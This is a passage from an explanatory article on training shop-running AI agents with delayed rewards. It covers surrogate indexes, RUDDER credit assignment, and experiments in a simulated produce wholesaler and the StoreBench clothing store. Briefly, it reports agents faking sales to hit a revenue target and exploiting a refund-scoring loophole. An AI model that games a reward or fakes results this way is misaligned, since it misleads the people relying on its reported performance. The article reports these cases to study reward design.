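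They also want agents to learn from one long stream of experience rather than from short, separate conversations. A step that does harm in the short term could then earn credit for what it achieves later, as advertising did in the simulated startup. They suggest letting users' reactions adjust the reward over time, to stop an agent from pursuing a single number at the expense of everything else. That might help with agents like the coffee roasters that faked sales to meet a revenue target, if someone noticed the fake sales.

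The obvious objections are time and cost. StoreBench's training run used 1,080 attempts of 7 to 15 simulated days each. If each attempt took ten days in a real shop, one shop would need almost 30 years to complete them all. A thousand shops could finish in less than three weeks, but running them would be expensive. Andon Market lost about $500 a day in its first four months, and at that rate the attempts would lose about $5.4 million.

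Attempts in real shops are also hard to compare, because no two take place under the same conditions. If a heat wave raised sales, training could reinforce whatever the agent did at the time, including its mistakes. Averaging over many attempts would reduce this problem but add time and cost.

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world can go no faster than the world itself, and they think this might slow AI's self-improvement. They also suggest that an agent could learn a model of its surroundings and use it to predict the results of its actions. A shop agent could then test a price in this model before charging it. But the agent would have to learn how customers react to prices from the same few, noisy sales, or get that knowledge from somewhere else.

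### Rewarding an earlier result

Developers could reward an agent for a proxy instead of waiting for the final result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several early results into a prediction of the late one. The method uses records from an experiment to measure how a decision changed the early results, and a separate set of records to measure how those early results relate to the late one.

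Suppose a shop tries a new delivery policy on a random group of customers. After three weeks, these customers place 0.5 more orders a month than the others and make 0.1 more complaints. In the shop's older records, each extra monthly order goes with $40 more profit over the next year, and each extra complaint goes with $60 less. After only three weeks, the shop can estimate that the policy will add 0.5 × $40 − 0.1 × $60, or $14, to its profit per customer over the next year.

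Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job training program with nine years of results. They used records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to predict the program's long-term effect in Riverside from the first six quarters alone. The prediction for employment came close to the actual effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the directly measured effect, so a good proxy can reduce noise as well as delay.

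Even when the experiment is sound, the method can fail if either of its two main assumptions is wrong. The first is that the decision affects the late result only through the early results in the index. If the new delivery policy also exhausts the drivers, who quit six months later, the $14 estimate will be too high. The second is that the relationship between early and late results in the older records still holds. Some of Andon Market's first customers came because they were curious about the AI, so their early visits may be a poor guide to how much later customers will spend.

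The two sets of records can't be used to test the first assumption, because neither contains both the decision and the late result. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indexes that have matched long-term results in several studies. Shops could share one, though each index would be reliable only for businesses and decisions like those it was tested on.

A proxy is more likely to fail in training than in an experiment, because training searches for any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that breaks the score's link with the late result. An early version of StoreBench gave an agent full credit for handling a return if it refunded at least a minimum share of the price, so the best strategy was to refund 80 cents on the dollar. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found the loophole and made the credit depend on how much of the money the customer got back.

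Bansal and colleagues had a similar problem when they first tried to train a buyer for their simulated produce wholesaler. They chose one small part of the job, restocking onions after a shortage, and scored each morning's order separately. The model's scores rose, but the business's profit over the full 90 days fell. The improvement in scores also did not carry over to other businesses.

An onion order also affects the rest of the business. It shares a truck, and possibly a delivery fee, with other products, takes up storage space, and uses cash that the business may need the next day. In early versions of the training, the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter because the agent had ordered more than would fit. These effects change the quarter's profit but are missing from the onion score, so Athey and colleagues' first assumption fails. A score that included them all would take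 much of the quarter to calculate.

### Dividing a late reward among earlier decisions

Another remedy keeps the late result but divides it among the decisions that led to it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a second model to predict the final result from the sequence of events so far. Each decision then gets a reward equal to the change in the prediction:

reward for a decision = prediction after it − prediction before it.

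Suppose the second model predicts at the start of the quarter that the wholesaler will make a profit of $6,000. On day 20, the agent sends a restaurant less than it ordered and the prediction falls to $4,500, so the agent gets a reward of −$1,500 for that decision. A new price for carrots leaves the prediction unchanged, so the reward is zero. When the agent starts protecting the restaurant from shortages on day 30, the prediction rises to $5,000, for a reward of $500. If the quarter ends with a profit of $5,000, the starting prediction and the three rewards add up to that amount.

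Because the total reward stays the same, the best strategy for the divided rewards is also the best strategy for the original reward. The main advantage over a proxy is that a bad prediction slows learning but doesn't teach the agent to pursue a different goal. RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with long delays. It also improved scores in Atari games, especially those with late rewards.

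But RUDDER doesn't make the result arrive sooner. The second model learns only from completed attempts, so it would need many finished quarters before it could link short deliveries to lost orders. It may also credit the wrong step. If its input includes the bank balance on the last day, it can predict the profit from that without using the short delivery that caused the loss. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away", and the method has to work around it.

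*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one of the simpler later methods, which divides the final reward equally among all the steps. A foolish discount in a profitable quarter then gets as much credit as a good purchase, and it would take many quarters to tell the two apart.

Daily cash flow can be a misleading reward because a store pays for stock before selling it, and many training methods give less weight to later money. Suppose a store buys shirts for $1,000 and sells them a month later for $1,100. If each day of waiting reduces the weight by 1%, the sale counts for only $814, and a profitable purchase looks like a loss of $186. An agent trained on daily cash might sell the stock it has and stop restocking. StoreBench offers developers a running score that reduces this problem by counting unsold stock at its clearance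 value. The changes in this score over the whole run still add up to the final result.

### Restarting a wholesaler on day 60

Bansal and colleagues eventually trained their model on profit for the whole quarter, but used the simulator's replay to avoid starting each attempt from the first day. They used four of their six simulated businesses for training and a fifth to help choose instructions and methods, and kept the sixth for a final test.

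The researchers first tried training a model to copy successful agents. They collected 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs in the training businesses and trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B to predict them. The model got much better at predicting the actions, but not at running the business. In 17 of 24 trials that began on day 60, it stopped early because of errors such as badly formed commands. It never earned more than the original agent had from the same morning. Copying may have worked so poorly because the records left out most of the successful agents' private reasoning.

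For the main training, Bansal and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. They picked an old run by one of the leading models and restored the business to a morning between day 60 and day 85. Qwen then played from that morning to the end of the quarter four times, with the same chance events as in the original run. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 if it didn't. The advantage was

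advantage = (reward − average reward) / average reward.

If one of four attempts wins, the average reward is 0.25. The winner's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.25, or +3, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.25, or −1. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced. If two attempts win, each has an advantage of only +1. If all four win or all four lose, every advantage is zero.

In one group of four, only one of Qwen's attempts did better than the original agent, losing $3,693 over the quarter instead of $3,953. That attempt started protecting all of its customers from shortages on day 82. The quarter ended a week later, too soon for most of the lost orders to show up in sales. But the simulator stands in for part of the late result by deducting an estimate of what lost customers would have bought in the following 28 days, so protecting them still improved the attempt's result.

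In another group, two attempts beat the original run and two narrowly failed.

| What happened after day 60 | Profit for the quarter | Difference from the original run | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered 1,364 kg in the first three days | −$2,725 | +$907 | +1 |
| Ordered 956 kg in the first three days | −$2,883 | +$748 | +1 |
| Withdrew protection from customers | −$3,725 | −$94 | −1 |
| Ran out of cash | −$3,737 | −$105 | −1 |

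The third attempt missed by only $94, but training discouraged it as strongly as it would have discouraged a much larger miss. Bansal and colleagues also tried using the dollar amount as the reward, which would distinguish small misses from large ones, but an attempt that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000. If three attempts each lost $20,000 and the fourth crashed, each of those three would look $15,000 better than the average of the other three attempts, so training would encourage it despite the loss. In the first four rounds, the share of attempts that finished fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% when attempts were simply compared with the original run. The two methods also calculated advantages differently, so the dollar rewards may not explain the whole gap.

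The main training used only 64 attempts, in 16 groups of four, and cost about $606 in computing. The model learned nothing from half of the groups, because the four attempts in each either all won or all lost.

### The test on an unseen business

Bansal and colleagues then ran Qwen in the sixth business for 12 quarters before training and 12 after, with the same instructions. Training made it much steadier. It reversed its decision to protect customers an average of 1.0 times a quarter, down from 5.8, and lost more than $10,000 in 1 of the 12 quarters, down from 3. Average profit rose by $1,489 (standard error $1,133), but the 95% interval runs from a decline of about $730 to a gain of about $3,710.

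| Average profit per quarter | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal quarters** | −$4,748 | −$3,557 |
| **Customer-loss quarters** | −$2,641 | −$1,578 |
| **Supplier-shock quarters** | −$10,564 | −$8,352 |
| **All quarters** | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The trained model still lost money on average in every kind of quarter and made a profit in only one of the 12. GPT-6 Astra earned an average of $1,969 in the same business, with less detailed instructions. The drop in large losses depends on only two quarters, so it could easily be luck. The drop in reversals is more convincing, and the untrained model's worst quarter shows why it could matter. A restaurant placed a normal onion order after a short delivery, and the model treated this as evidence that shortages did no harm. Over two days, it issued 31 commands to withdraw protection. The resulting shortages totaled 441 kg,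 and the simulator deducted $4,177 for lost customers.

However, training mainly made the model better at following a rule that the researchers had already worked out from the late results of the first four businesses. Its instructions told it to start protecting every customer on the first morning and seldom stop, so it didn't have to discover that shortages drive customers away. Training barely changed how often it recognized that empty shelves had hidden some of the demand, which was about 85% of cases before and 86% after.

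The instructions may also have mattered more than the training. In the fifth business, Qwen3.8 went from an average loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216 with better instructions alone. Training added another $1,203, with a standard error of $2,562. The first gain probably overstates how much the instructions help, because part of it came from preventing crashes and Bansal and colleagues had refined the instructions on this same business. But the apparent gain from training depended on counting the untrained model's one failed quarter as a loss of $25,000. Bansal and colleagues selected the untrained model under their own rule, and took both models to the final test.

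### Emergency purchases on 72 days out of 90

To keep its promise to protect customers, the trained Qwen model relied on the local market, which charges about two and a half times the wholesale price. It bought there on 72 of the 90 days and spent $11,868 a quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Both agents obtained almost the same total amount of produce relative to demand, but Qwen bought much more of it at the last minute.

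The model could usually have bought from a wholesaler instead of making emergency purchases. About 90% of the emergency spending, or $10,630 a quarter, was for produce that a wholesaler had offered on credit the business could afford. At wholesale prices, this produce would have cost roughly $4,200. The difference of about $6,400 is more than the model's average loss. But Bansal and colleagues checked each purchase separately, without replaying the quarter. Larger wholesale orders would have tied up cash and left some produce unsold, so the real saving would be smaller.

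The researchers may have caused the problem by instructing the model to hold no more of a product than it could sell before the shop marked down the price. For 12 of the 20 products in the sixth business, the markdown came after two days, although the products stayed good for at least a week. The model held enough stock for 0.89 days on average, while its suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver. Less than 1% of the produce went to waste, so the model had room to order more.

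The researchers added this instruction after training, so the model had never practiced with it. The training attempts also covered only the last 5 to 30 days of a quarter, so the model had little practice building up stock early in the quarter. The emergency purchases used so much cash that in five of the 12 quarters, the business couldn't pay for some of the protection it had promised. Reliably protecting customers helped only if the agent also changed how it ordered and managed its cash.

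### A clothing store with nothing but losses

The first four rounds of StoreBench's training produced no learning signal because the agent, Qwen3.5-27B, started out too weak. 70% of the final score depends on profit, 20% on shipping orders on time and handling returns, and 10% on staying at work until the end. The profit part can't go below zero, and the agent nearly always lost money, so its better and worse attempts got almost the same score.

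Raghuvanshi and colleagues then let the profit part of the reward fall as low as −2 during training. A store that lost a little now scored better than one that lost a lot, and the model began to improve. The delay stayed the same, which suggests that a clearer reward can help, although the researchers also adjusted other settings during the run.

After training on five short tasks, the model ran the store in 11 new ones that lasted 30 to 45 days. Its average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of runs that ended with a profit rose from 3% to 72%. It shipped 89% of orders on time, up from 65%. But it passed only three of its 99 runs and scored below a scripted checklist on all 11 tasks. In eight runs of a task that involved rebuilding the shop, it stopped working after about six days, which the untrained model had never done.

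The gains came mostly from routine work. The trained model rarely changed prices and placed fewer orders for new stock than before training, although the results of these decisions are the hardest to interpret. It also wasted fewer steps. Each run had a limit of 150 turns, and the untrained model usually ran out about halfway through the task, so some of the improvement came from getting further before the limit. Raghuvanshi and colleagues think that learning to price and buy well would probably take longer training.

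Even the best models had room to improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.700, while a scripted rule averaged 0.764. People with experience in online retail averaged 0.708, or 0.656 counting only their first completed attempt at each task. Ordering too little was a common mistake here too, occurring in 26% of the models' runs. Four models scored above 0.96 when they ran the store for a full year, but that version had no sudden shocks and used a different harness, so the scores don't show that longer experience made the models better at running the store.

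### Why a real shop can't go back to day 60

Athey and colleagues describe each person in an experiment as having two possible results, one with the program and one without, but the records contain only the one that happened. A shop has the same problem with every decision, since nobody can return its stock, customers and suppliers to an earlier state and let the agent choose again. Bansal and colleagues can replay the same situation and see both results, so even a $94 difference between two runs comes entirely from the agents' decisions.

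A company could compare decisions by trying them in different shops, but it would need many shops. The best and worst of the four attempts above differed by $1,012. If the quarterly profits of similar shops typically vary by $5,000 for other reasons, the company would need about 383 shops for each choice to detect that difference reliably, by the same formula as in the price test.

A simulator avoids this expense, but its designers must decide in advance how customers react. Bansal and colleagues based demand from walk-in shoppers on public sales data and consulted wholesalers about how the business works, then wrote the rules for how restaurants respond to shortages. A model trained in the simulator learns to deal with those rules, but real restaurants may be more or less forgiving of shortages. Misjudging their reaction in either direction could be expensive. In the fifth business, adding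 the rules on protecting customers and limiting stock raised average profit by $10,616 in quarters when shortages drove customers away, and lowered it by $9,346 in quarters when they didn't.
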